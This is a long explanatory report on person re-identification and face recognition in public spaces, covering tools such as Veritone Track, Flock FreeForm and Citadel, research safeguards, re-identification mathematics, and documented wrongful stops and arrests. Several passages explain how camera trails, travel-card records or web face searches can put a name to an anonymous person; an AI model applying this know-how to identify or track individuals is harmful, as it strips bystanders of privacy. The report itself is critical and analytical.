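In a press release on 8 October 2025, KIT called for safeguards in the "forthcoming" standard, which had been published twelve days earlier. The paper describes the plans for 802.11bf as having no privacy protections at all, which is too harsh for the published version. The amendment defines protected forms of many sensing messages, including the reports that carry measurements, and has a security setting that can require protection for devices that haven't joined the network.

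These measures make it harder for an outsider to read the sensing results, but the network's owner can still use the results. The measures also apply to the new sensing messages, not to the ordinary beamforming feedback that BFId records, so they don't fix the vulnerability the researchers found.

They also give the people in the room no control. Under 802.11bf, a device can decline a request to take part in a measurement, but someone walking past has no way to opt out. The amendment's table of contents lists no section on the consent or anonymity of the people sensed, and a general notice at the front leaves users of IEEE standards to consider data privacy under applicable laws.

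## Tools that track people without using faces

A re-ID search starts from a picture, but an investigator may have only a witness's description, such as a heavy man in a black and white hat. Several companies now sell software that finds people in video from a description, and some of it can then follow a person from camera to camera by clothing, build and hair. The companies present these tools as more private than face recognition.

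### Searching by description

The older method uses a fixed list of attributes. A network labels each recorded person with attributes such as hair colour, type of shoes and whether they carry a backpack, and the operator picks from the list. Such traits are called soft biometrics because they narrow down who someone is without being unique. Suppose half of a crowd of 50,000 is male, one in ten people wears a red jacket and one in twenty wears a white hat. If these traits are independent, about 125 people have all three.

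Labelling errors also build up. If the network gets each attribute right 90% of the time and the operator asks for five, a filter that requires all five to match will miss about 41% of the images it should return.

Typed search doesn't need a list. It uses two networks, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings have the same length and can be compared directly. Developers train them together on captioned pictures, and CLIP, the model that CLIP-ReID starts from, learned this way. For a batch of N pictures and their N captions, half of the training loss is

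L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j. This is the same kind of quiz as the identity loss, except that the network has to choose the right caption instead of the right person. Suppose a picture scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.15 with two others. With τ at 0.05, the right caption gets a probability of 84% and the loss is 0.17. The other half of the loss asks for the right picture for each caption.

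The software turns the typed sentence into an embedding and ranks the stored images by similarity to it. The image embeddings don't depend on the search, so an operator can search old footage for something nobody was looking for when it was recorded. The software returns a top result even if nobody in the footage fits the description, and these models sometimes attach a colour to the wrong garment.

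A one-sentence description rarely singles out one person. But the operator can click on a promising result and use that image, which has far more detail than the description, as a re-ID query.

### Veritone Track

MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025) describes Track, a tool from the US video analytics company Veritone. Users can search for people by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories, and assemble the results into a timeline across locations. Agencies can add footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and residents' phones or doorbell cameras. Track had 400 customers in 2025, including police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024.

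Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, told the magazine that the vision behind Track was "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in identifying possible criminals. Track also works when a face is hidden. In its headline, the magazine described Track as a way around face recognition bans, but its reporter could not establish whether any agency used it where a ban applied.

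Veritone's Track comes from re-ID research. The company acquired the technology in 2022 from Vision Semantics, a spin-off that grew out of a professor's work on tracking people and vehicles in public spaces, according to Queen Mary University of London. The first version, then called Tracker, built on the spin-off's re-ID tool, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone buys Vision Semantics, gets Deloitte nod for growth*.

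Veritone's *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest* says the software works "without using biometric data". The user defines a person as an object, and the software looks for similar-looking people in other videos. Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, used the phrase "human-like objects" in Government Technology's *New Vehicle Tracking AI Aims to Address Privacy Concerns*. He gave shoes, clothes and sunglasses as examples of what the software matches.

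The company has also described using traits of the body itself. Gacek mentioned height and distinguishing marks to StateScoop (2024), and a spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users can't search by it. These traits can last for years, so "not biometric" is a doubtful description in the everyday sense, whether or not it is legally correct.

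Veritone has also advertised that Track can uniquely identify people without personally identifiable information. This claim is hard to accept, because a timeline of one person's movements is information about that person even without a name. Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows*, a July 2026 product brief, makes the narrower claim that Track "does not perform automated identification", which is reasonable if identification means supplying a name.

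The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said Track was the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen in use at scale in the US. Jay Stanley, one of its policy analysts, called it "potentially authoritarian". Gacek replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool. But an operator can use the same search for either purpose, depending on whose picture they select and how much footage the agency has loaded.

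Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney, pointed out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter looks the same to the software every day. He considered tracking such a person "pretty equivalent to face recognition". The comparison is fair for one season and a distinctive outfit, but face recognition can still link sightings after the person changes clothes. The two methods also differ in accuracy. The article gives no error rate for Track, but when Asperti, Naldi and Fiorilla tested a specialist re-ID model on unfamiliar airport cameras, its top result was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

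In 2025 Steelberg said Track was less than a year from working on live video. Intel's brief still describes it as a tool for recorded video.

### Typed searches on Flock's cameras

In August 2025, Flock Safety, a US company best known for cameras that read number plates, announced a tool that lets police search in everyday language (Bloomberg Law, *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech*, 2025). The company's *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example search. Searches can include cameras shared by other agencies, businesses and campuses, and users can request alerts for possible matches.

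Police have used FreeForm to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to search records behind 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. The queries include "person on skateboard" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", and some searches covered many hundreds of cameras. Other searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Flock now says it blocks searches about race, skin tone or ethnicity. The filter may have been added after the searches that mentioned race, or it may have missed them.

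The alerts work like a watchlist of descriptions instead of particular people. WIRED's reporters reconstructed part of the interface from code that Flock sends to users' browsers, and TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* summarises what they found. An officer can have the software watch the video cameras in part of a city and send an alert when someone fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs". Near a hospital, that description would fit much of the staff, and every alert could be a correct match.

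Flock's public statements about searching for people have been confusing. Its website said its cameras "are not designed to search for people", but in September 2026 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote to a US Senate committee that searching the images for people was possible. According to *How do you solve a problem like Flock?* (Crimmins, 2026), Flock says people search works only on its video cameras, not its plate readers, and uses visible details such as shirt colour, "not a biometric template". Crimmins adds that Axon and Motorola have the same or similar technology, so a city that drops Flock may not get rid of the function.

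Flock is also testing OS Investigate, which searches by patterns of movement. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026), again based on WIRED's reporting, describes 14 prompts that need no plate, name or physical description. One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Most of the examples involve vehicles. Flock says the features may change before a wider release.

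A camera network sold without face recognition can gain it later. *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a company other than Flock is offering police face recognition for Flock's cameras.

### Object-search software that also matches people

Veritone and Flock designed their tools to find people, but Nguyen and colleagues found that software built to find objects can match people too. Police can use object search, which the researchers call instance search, to find every appearance of a particular car or bag in hours of video. A police force that wanted to avoid tracking people might choose a model trained only on objects, and the study tested whether that would prevent it.

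The researchers used YouTube-VIS, a collection of videos with labelled objects in 40 categories, to make two training sets of about 93,000 images each. The first contained 1,792 people and 1,516 other objects, and the second contained 3,304 objects and no people. They cut each object out of its background, trained networks to place images of the same object close together, and then used the networks to search for people.

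CLIP reached 86.8% mAP when trained without examples of people and 88.7% when trained with them. Three other networks scored 2.5 to 3.4 points lower without people in their training data. These gaps may slightly understate the value of human examples, because the training set without people had twice as many different objects.

| mAP for people, % | Trained with people | Trained without people | CLIP before this training | Trained from scratch, without people |
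|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS | 88.7 | 86.8 | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| OVIS (objects partly hidden) | 68.4 | 66.9 | 44.6 | 57.2 |
| CUHK03, hand-drawn boxes | 34.7 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| Market-1501 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 14.7 | 17.7 |

The last column is the strongest evidence for the main claim. The version trained from scratch learned only from the set without people, and it still reached 78.4%. The 86.8% is weaker evidence because the 400 million web images used to train CLIP already included many people.

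Accuracy was much lower on surveillance images. YouTube-VIS follows each person within a single short video, so the images to be matched mostly show the same clothes in the same light, seconds apart. CUHK03 and Market-1501 require matches between cameras. CLIP trained without people scored 33.8% on CUHK03 and 23.5% on Market-1501, while CLIP-ReID, a specialist re-ID model, scored 39.8% and 50.6% in Balasubramanian's cross-site test. The tests differ in their details, but the model trained without people seems to come fairly close to the specialist on CUHK03 and to fall far behind it on Market-1501.

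### Why training on objects is enough

A network has to pick up colour, texture, markings, proportions and the arrangement of parts to tell apart two brown dogs or two red cars. The same features distinguish a person in a striped jumper with a grey bag from one in a plain jumper with a rucksack. The network computes an embedding for any image it receives, even if it has no category for what the image shows. Nguyen and colleagues call this overlearning, a term from earlier work on networks that pick up sensitive information nobody trained them to find.

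Much of the matching relies on what people wear and carry. On CUHK03 images reduced to upper clothing, the model trained without people reached 25.6% mAP, compared with 33.8% for the whole person. With only bags, it reached 18.5%.

Removing faces, or training without people, doesn't by itself stop a tool from singling someone out. CLIP-ReID matched people in ENTIRe-ID, where every face is blurred, and these object models matched people without any human examples from their developers. A buyer therefore has to test a product on people to find out whether it can follow them.

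### Two safeguards

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of suppressing the ability to search for people. The first, index exclusion, runs a detector on each video frame and leaves anything labelled "person" out of the searchable index. People the detector labels as something else stay searchable, and objects it labels as people disappear from the results.

The second safeguard, confusion loss, changes the network itself. Training normally pulls images of one person together, while this loss pushes them apart:

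L_conf = (1/γ) log [ 1 + Σ exp(γ(s_ij − m)) ]

The sum covers pairs of person images in the training batch whose similarity s_ij is above a margin m, and γ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. With γ at 10 and m at 0.2, a single pair with a similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.60, and a pair at 0.3 gives 0.13. The full training loss adds this term to the ordinary object-matching loss, so the network has to push images of people apart while keeping images of each car or dog together.

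This method needs pictures of people for training, which a developer may have been trying to avoid. The researchers stopped training after one pass through the data because longer training made person matching better again.

| mAP, % | No safeguard | Index exclusion | Confusion loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, YouTube-VIS | 86.8 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| Other objects, YouTube-VIS | 89.9 | 89.0 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
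| People, OVIS | 66.9 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Other objects, OVIS | 63.5 | 63.0 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| People, CUHK03 | 33.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| People, Market-1501 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Together, the safeguards cut person matching on YouTube-VIS to 1.7%, but they also lowered performance on other objects by about 8 points there and by 12 points on OVIS. The confusion loss causes almost all of this drop. Index exclusion alone removes most of the person matching and lowers performance on other objects by less than one point, so it is the better choice if the operator can be trusted to leave it on. But it doesn't change the network, so anyone who controls the software could switch it off and index the stored video again.

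The confusion loss does better on Market-1501, where index exclusion left 3.7%. The detector probably mislabels more people in small, low-quality images, and the confusion loss still protects those people because it doesn't depend on the detector.

### Bags, jackets and detector errors

The confusion loss works less well when the image doesn't look like a person. On CUHK03, a model protected by the loss scored 0.6% mAP when matching whole people, but 6.1% on strips from the middle of the body, 4.1% on images of bags and 3.0% on upper clothing. An investigator would still get mostly wrong results at these scores, but 6.1% is nearly half of the 13.0% that the unprotected model scored on the same strips.

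The researchers ran this test only on the confusion loss. They leave open whether some religious or cultural garments, if rare in the training images, could get past it more easily. Index exclusion has a more obvious gap because people have legitimate reasons to search for bags. If the software indexes a distinctive rucksack separately from its owner, a search for the rucksack can return the owner's route. Blocking that would mean giving up bag searches, which may be why the police bought the tool.

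Index exclusion may also protect some groups less than others. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that found differences in detection accuracy by skin tone, age and gender, but they did not measure how these differences affect index exclusion. In their design, only a person the detector mistakes for another object remains searchable, because a person it misses entirely never enters the index. Testing for unequal protection would therefore mean counting how often the detector makes this mistake for each group, on real surveillance footage, rather than relying on overall detection rates.

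## How one identification puts a name to a whole trail

Re-ID software groups the sightings it attributes to one person into a time-ordered trail and labels the trail with a number. Identifying that person once puts a name on the whole trail, including sightings from before the identification.

Suppose a shopping centre matches visitors by face but has no names. Its cameras have recorded "person 4471" on nine days this month, twice going into a clinic on the second floor. On the tenth day, 4471 pays with a card registered to a named customer. The till records the time of the payment, and a camera shows 4471 standing there at that time. Anyone with access to both records can now name the person who visited the clinic.

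A registered travel card used at a ticket gate can identify someone in the same way, and so can a phone that software has matched to the person on video. A trail that ends at the same front door every night points to a household, though not always to one member of it. A stranger's photograph can also provide the link. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how New York published taxi data with the cabs' numbers so poorly hidden that others recovered them. Press photographs of celebrities often showed a cab's number, so people could track the celebrities' rides in the data.

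### Longer trails are easier to name and more often wrong

If the chance of identifying a person by name from any one sighting is p, the chance of doing so from at least one of n sightings is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 2%, the chance over 50 sightings is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Errors build up too. If each link between two sightings is correct with probability q, a chain of k links is entirely correct with probability q^k. With q at 95%, a chain of ten links is entirely correct about 60% of the time.

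| Sightings in the trail | Chance that at least one names the person | Chance that every link is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 81% |
| 11 | 20% | 60% |
| 25 | 40% | 29% |
| 50 | 64% | 8% |

A trail of 50 sightings is therefore likely to get a name and very likely to include some of another person's movements.

Both formulas assume that the sightings or links are independent, but they rarely are. Someone who always wears a hood is hard to identify on any camera. If half the people have a 4% chance of being named per sighting and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but only about 44% of people are named after 50 sightings. Linking errors also cluster, for example among people in the same uniform, so more trails would be completely right than the table shows, and the rest would contain more mistakes.

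The 95% figure is too high for software working alone, since CLIP-ReID's top result was usually wrong on unfamiliar airport cameras. If each link has an 80% chance of being correct, all ten links are correct only 11% of the time. A person who checks each link can catch some mistakes.

The trail's accuracy also depends on how the software builds it. If it matches each sighting to the one before, a single mistake can make the rest of the trail follow a stranger. With ten links that are each 95% accurate, an average of 7.6 of the ten added sightings show the right person, assuming the software never returns to that person after a mistake. Matching every sighting to the original picture would give an average of 9.5 at the same accuracy, but that accuracy is harder to reach when the original shows the person from another side or in other clothes.

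### How few places single one person out

Even without a face match, a trail can identify someone, because few people are in the same places at the same times. The best-known evidence is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which de Montjoye and colleagues used 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record showed the hour of a call or message and the antenna that handled it. The researchers picked a few of one person's place-and-time points at random and counted how many people in the data matched all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

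Researchers call this measure unicity. For m known points, it is

U(m) = share of people u for whom M(P_u) = 1

where P_u is a random set of m points from person u's trail and M(P_u) is the number of people whose trails contain all of them.

The number of points needed to single someone out varies with the data. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) measured this in 100,000 trails from Japan, after recovering the real dates. One point singled out about 13% of people, two points about 97%, and three or more nearly everyone. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, China, and that extra points raised this only to about 80%. It suggests that many people there made few calls or used several numbers, which leaves less of a trail.

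People may be easy to single out even in a larger population than the one studied in 2013, where more people could share the same points. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimated that four points, each accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour, would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. It also calculated a lower bound of 22%, which is still far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

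Blurring times and places gives limited protection when an attacker has a whole day's movements. *There goes Wally* (2018) compared the daily traces of 1.2 million users. With times rounded to an hour and places to 125 kilometres, the chance of a unique match was still 32%.

### From a unique trail to a name

A person can be unique in a dataset without being identified. De Montjoye and colleagues named nobody in their 2013 study, although *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes the result as a way to de-identify users "with an accuracy of 95%". The team drew the known points from the same records they searched, so the points always matched exactly. A real attacker has points from other sources, such as receipts or social media posts, with errors and gaps, and still needs a source that gives a name.

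Actual attacks have been much less successful. The survey *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a comparison of seven leading methods, the best of which re-identified only about 20% of people. In an earlier experiment, a researcher guessed drivers' home addresses from two months of their movements, then used the addresses to look for names. The best method correctly named 9 of 172 drivers, or 5%.

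Attackers can identify more people if they already know where those people live and work. With those addresses, they could identify up to 35% of a network's users from the two phone masts each person used most, according to a study cited in *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*. People in small groups are even easier to identify. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) cites an experiment that identified more than 80% of the traces from 100 volunteers' phones.

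These figures don't transfer directly to cameras. A phone reports from almost everywhere its owner goes, while a camera trail has gaps and may include sightings of a stranger, which would make a search for an exact match fail. But a camera locates a person to within a few metres and a second or so. Suppose an unnamed trail passes a station's ticket gates at 8:02 on Monday, when 30 travel cards were used, and at 8:11 on Tuesday, when 25 were. If only one card was used both times, it probably belongs to the person on the trail, and if it is registered, the registration gives a name. Two or three cards could match if regular commuters took the same train, but a third morning would usually settle which is the right one.

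### Face search engines built from the web

A face search engine built from the web covers far more people than police photographs, which include only people the police have dealt with. It downloads photographs from public web pages, computes an embedding for each face and stores it with the page's address. A search returns pages that show a similar face, and a page such as a staff profile or a sports club's results will often name the person shown.

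Clearview AI says it has collected tens of billions of images for its face searches. PimEyes offers face search to the public. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how little work it takes to get from a face to a name and home address. They filmed strangers with camera glasses, sent the faces to PimEyes and used a language model to pick out names from the pages PimEyes found. They then looked up the addresses on people-search websites.

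A huge gallery also contains many lookalikes. The UK street test, at a threshold of 55, had a false match rate of one in 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 10 billion photographs would return about 100 pictures of strangers. A web search engine therefore needs a stricter threshold, or a user who can rule out wrong results by checking the pages they came from. Several pages that give the same name and the right city are much better evidence than one similar face.

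Re-ID makes a face search more likely to succeed. A masked or distant person may be impossible to look up from the frame that interests an investigator, but the trail may include a frame from an hour earlier in which the same person looked straight at a camera, and that one frame is enough for the search.

### French police and the looting of October 2026

On the weekend of 17 October 2026, protests in France over the cost of living turned into rioting and looting, and police had to identify suspects from large amounts of video. *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, describes a dozen specialists in Paris with access to 80,000 security cameras, including those in the region's transport system. Their first clue is often a video on TikTok or Instagram, which they try to place on a map and match to a crime.

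An officer whom AFP identifies only as Bruno used one camera after another to follow four young people with their haul almost to their home addresses. AFP describes him painstakingly watching screens and mentions no re-ID software. Police can therefore follow people home without AI, but an officer has to spend time on each group of suspects.

Citadel, software from the French company Orasio, can do part of this work. According to *La police utilise Citadel, une IA surpuissante, pour traquer les pilleurs* (Bernard, 2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper 20 Minutes, it reached the interior ministry in June 2026, and investigators were using it on the looting videos by October. An investigator types a description, such as a black balaclava, a green Adidas rucksack and white Nike shoes. Once the software has found that person, it can look for them in all its other videos. Bernard gives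 no error rates. Most of the looters dressed entirely in black and many wore masks, which would make them hard to tell apart by clothing.

Orasio's co-founder, Florian Fournier, says Citadel does no face recognition. But the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that police would use face recognition to compare social media images with mugshots, and Bernard assumes they will use a different tool for this. The mugshots are in TAJ, a police records database that held 18 million names and 8 million face images in 2024, according to *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in France* (Lelieur, 2024). Police ran 375,747 face searches on it in 2019, about 1,000 a day, according to a parliamentary report cited by The Connexion.

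Police could combine these tools to get from a description to a name. They could use Citadel to trace someone in a balaclava back to video recorded before the person put it on, then search TAJ for a match to the face. Neither AFP nor Bernard reports that police have done this, and AFP describes face matching only for social media images, not for footage from the 80,000 cameras. But leaving face recognition out of Citadel doesn't keep the people it follows anonymous if an investigator can export a frame and search for the face elsewhere.

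The same search works on anyone in the picture. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, which wants a complete ban, says in *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) that Darmanin's announcement was about identifying participants in the protest movement, a much larger group than the looters. A video of a looted shop may well show marchers and bystanders too, and the software can't determine which of them committed a crime.

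### How long the sightings last

How long an operator keeps its data limits how far back a person can be traced once they are identified. In France, operators can in principle keep surveillance video for one month, or longer if it is needed for an investigation, according to Service-Public's *Surveillance cameras on public roads and in places open to the public*.

If a network films a commuter four times a day, with the same 2% chance of identification per sighting, thirty days of storage gives 120 sightings and a 91% chance of at least one identification. Three days gives 12 sightings and a 22% chance. The real gap is probably smaller, because the same cameras film the commuter in much the same way each day, so the sightings aren't independent. Whatever the size of that gap, with three days of storage the operator can look back over only three days of the commuter's movements after an identification,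 instead of thirty.

This protection works only if the operator deletes everything that makes up the trail. If it erases the video but keeps the embeddings, times and camera numbers, it can still search for the person and reconstruct the route. Copies that investigators have exported will also outlast the limit.

With short retention, footage may be deleted before police know they need it, because some victims report a crime late or, as Bruno told AFP, only post about it online. This would have mattered less in the hunt for the looters, because the Paris team started work on the Monday and would still have had time to copy Saturday's footage under a three-day limit. A short default period, with a power to preserve video of a reported crime, would keep much of the benefit for investigators without storing everyone's movements for a month.

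### Who can search, and what the logs show

Every camera network that joins a shared search adds sightings of a person, which give more chances to name them and reveal more about their life. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two or three sightings near a crime scene may be enough to raise suspicion, while a larger number may show that someone often enters a religious or political building. If the cameras and the named records belong to separate organisations, and each request needs approval, an investigator can still name a suspect but can't easily name everyone in a crowd.

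Police can search many camera networks at once when those networks share access. In May 2025, a police officer in Goshen, Indiana, searched 6,474 networks of Flock's number plate readers, according to an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, described in *Les policiers passent au crible des milliers de caméras Flock*. A plate is particularly easy to match to a name because a government register links it to an owner.

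Police equipment can allow searches that the rules forbid. French law lets only specially authorised officers use TAJ, and only during an investigation. Yet police have photographed people during identity checks and searched TAJ for their faces from work phones, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*, which summarises an investigation by the news organisation Disclose. In *Usage prohibé de logiciels de reconnaissance faciale par les forces de l'ordre*, the member of parliament Élisa Martin asked the interior minister about the practice, which she said dated back to 2022.

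Outsiders can't check such rules if they don't know that a tool exists. Disclose's *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software* reports that French police acquired video analysis software from the Israeli company BriefCam in 2015 and that the interior ministry concealed its use for eight years. The software can also recognise faces.

A log of searches makes misuse easier to prove, but only if the entries are informative and somebody reads them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found entries in Flock's logs where officers had given "LMAO", "hehe" or "idk" as the reason for a search. If a system accepts any text as a reason, an auditor cannot tell a real investigation from curiosity. Requiring a case number would let the auditor compare each search with a case file, and an officer would have to invent a case or misuse a real one to hide a personal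 search.

Prosecutors have charged five Indianapolis officers with misusing plate readers, and one of them allegedly used the department's 300 Flock cameras to follow several women, including his former wife, according to *Cinq policiers poursuivis pénalement pour avoir utilisé abusivement les caméras « Flock »*. An officer following someone this way would already know her name, so keeping names out of the camera system would not have protected the women.

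## What identification in public costs people, and what it gains

Face recognition most visibly harms people when police or shop staff confront them over something somebody else did. On 23 February 2024, a police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people in areas affected by violence, to his brother, who was on a watchlist and on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson.

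The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the officers doubted the match. They still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group backing his case, says on its page *Facial recognition fight* that they also checked him for scars and tattoos and held him for over 20 minutes, although he had shown them several identity documents. The Met later paid him a settlement. He lost a wider challenge to the force's policy in April 2026 and is seeking to appeal.

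The officers noticed the problem but continued the stop despite their doubt. Reviewers also get the hardest comparisons, because software raises a false alert only when two faces look alike, as the two brothers' faces did in this case.

Officers often acted on wrong alerts in the Met's early facial recognition trials. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From Wild West to responsible AI testing in the wild*, count 27 occasions between 2016 and 2019 on which officers approached someone after an alert. The match was confirmed as correct on only ten of them. In Romford, officers stopped a 14-year-old boy who had been misidentified. Two academics studying the Met's use of the technology described him as "visibly distressed and clearly intimidated".

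The Met's recent figures are much better. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, eight of whom were Black. These are the force's own counts. It also says no false alert has ever led to an arrest, but that excludes people like Thompson, whom officers detained and threatened with arrest.

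### When the software may have been right

Shop staff can throw out the wrong person even when the system's alert is correct. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how a Sainsbury's in south London received an alert about one customer and staff threw out another, Warren Rajah. To find out whether he was on the watchlist, Rajah had to send his passport and a photograph of his face to Facewatch, the company that supplies the system. Both companies blamed human error.

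The mistake can also be in the watchlist. Staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. The system had apparently recognised the right man, but the accusation against him was false. More accurate software would make this kind of error worse, because it would identify wrongly listed people more reliably.

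The same risk arises with official records. The UK's Home Office plans to use live face recognition for administrative immigration enforcement. The3million, a group for EU citizens in the UK, warns that the system could wrongly flag people because of errors in the records (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026).

### Arrests based on a photo search

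Retrospective searches have led to worse outcomes. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In his lawsuit, he accuses the detective of relying on the match alone, although the force's policy is to treat a match only as a lead. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed.

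In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail because of a face recognition mistake and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face recognition.

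CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that the case began with a face search.

An invented example shows why a second look at the photographs isn't enough. Suppose police run 100 searches, and half the suspects are in the gallery. The software ranks the right person first for 45 of those 50 and returns somebody else in the other 55 searches. A reviewer who keeps 95% of the right matches and rejects 80% of the wrong ones passes on about 43 right leads and 11 wrong ones, so one lead in five points to an innocent person. Detectives then check where each person was at the time, which works better because it doesn't depend on appearance. If this rules out 95% of the remaining wrong leads,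 the share falls to about 1%.

After three misidentifications and the lawsuits that followed, Detroit police adopted stricter rules in 2024. According to BridgeDetroit, the rules require other evidence, besides a face recognition match, that links a suspect to the crime. Police used face recognition nine times in 2025, 91% less often than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Detectives may have stopped making only weak searches, or they may have given up some useful ones as well.

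### What a correct match gives away

A correct match can harm someone because it shows where they were. Suppose a camera outside an addiction clinic matches a man who is on a watchlist because of a court order. He may be obeying the order, but the officers now know he was at the clinic. A camera outside a mosque, a union office or a lawyer's practice could reveal something equally private. Under the Met's rules, this risk falls mainly on people on the watchlist because the system deletes everyone else's templates, but a re-ID system that keeps all its embeddings extends the risk to everyone it records.

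Correct matches also lead to stops. An evaluation of live face recognition in Essex covered 173 alerts, 143 interventions by officers and 57 arrests, with no false positives, according to ID Tech's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). So 86 interventions interrupted someone's day without leading to an arrest, though some of these may have been welcome or necessary.

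### Why consent doesn't work in the street

A phone's owner chooses to enrol their face, can use a passcode instead and can turn the feature off. The phone compares a face only with its owner's template. A street camera has to scan a face before it can identify the person, so its operator can't get their consent first. Excluding people who had refused in advance would require recognising them, and asking people on the watchlist for consent would defeat its purpose.

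In a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the police and the railway tried to rely on consent by recruiting volunteers, 312 for the first phase and 201 for the second, and giving each a €25 gift card. Other passengers could avoid the cameras by following signs to a separate area. As Yeung and Li describe, critics objected that passengers who walked through the test area were also research subjects, whether or not they had noticed the signs. The volunteers' own consent was also doubtful, because they carried transmitters and had not been told everything these recorded.

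Signs warning of cameras work less well when the cameras cover the only convenient route. At the first few London trials, people could not avoid walking past the cameras.

### Do people stay away?

In August 2026, Open Rights Group (2026) and seven other organisations, including Liberty, Big Brother Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plans for live face recognition. They warned that people who expect to be scanned may be less willing to see a doctor or lawyer, speak to a journalist, or take part in a union or protest (known as a chilling effect).

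A 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel found that Londoners aged 16 to 24 were the most likely to say they would stay away from events where the Met was using live facial recognition. This measures intentions rather than behaviour. Some people who say they would avoid a festival will go anyway, and others may change their route without telling a pollster.

Researchers could measure how cameras affect behaviour by counting people at the same place on days with and without them, and comparing the change with that at a similar place that had no cameras. But a simple count could easily miss the people who matter most. If 50 of the 10,000 people who use a street each day are visiting an immigration adviser, and half of those 50 stay away, the total falls by only 0.25%.

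Police see some deterrence as a benefit. *Police deploy facial recognition technology to help identify criminals*, from the office of Nottinghamshire's Police and Crime Commissioner, who oversees the force, says that the marked van "works as a deterrent". Everyone else can also see the van and the advance notices that may keep offenders away.

### Protesters and private searches

Police officers can misuse surveillance systems for private ends. Officers in Indianapolis were charged with misusing plate readers, and one allegedly followed his former wife. Police can also use these systems officially to monitor lawful political activity. During its trials of live face recognition, South Wales Police used the technology at a peaceful anti-arms protest. This can discourage people from attending the next protest even if police arrest no one.

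Crow's Nest links to a 404 Media report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County told US police to monitor people opposing Flock cameras. The report's headline refers to "suspicious behavior" at city council meetings. Speaking against a camera contract is ordinary local politics, and a police force that treats it as suspicious might also misuse a watchlist to target critics.

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the London challenge with Thompson. She often attends or organises protests and was concerned that the Met could use the cameras at them.

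### Wanted people found

The arrests are the best evidence of benefit. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including those of over 100 sex offenders. More than 1,400 of those arrested have been charged or cautioned. The remaining third weren't necessarily arrested by mistake, since some people are wanted for missing a court date rather than for a new offence.

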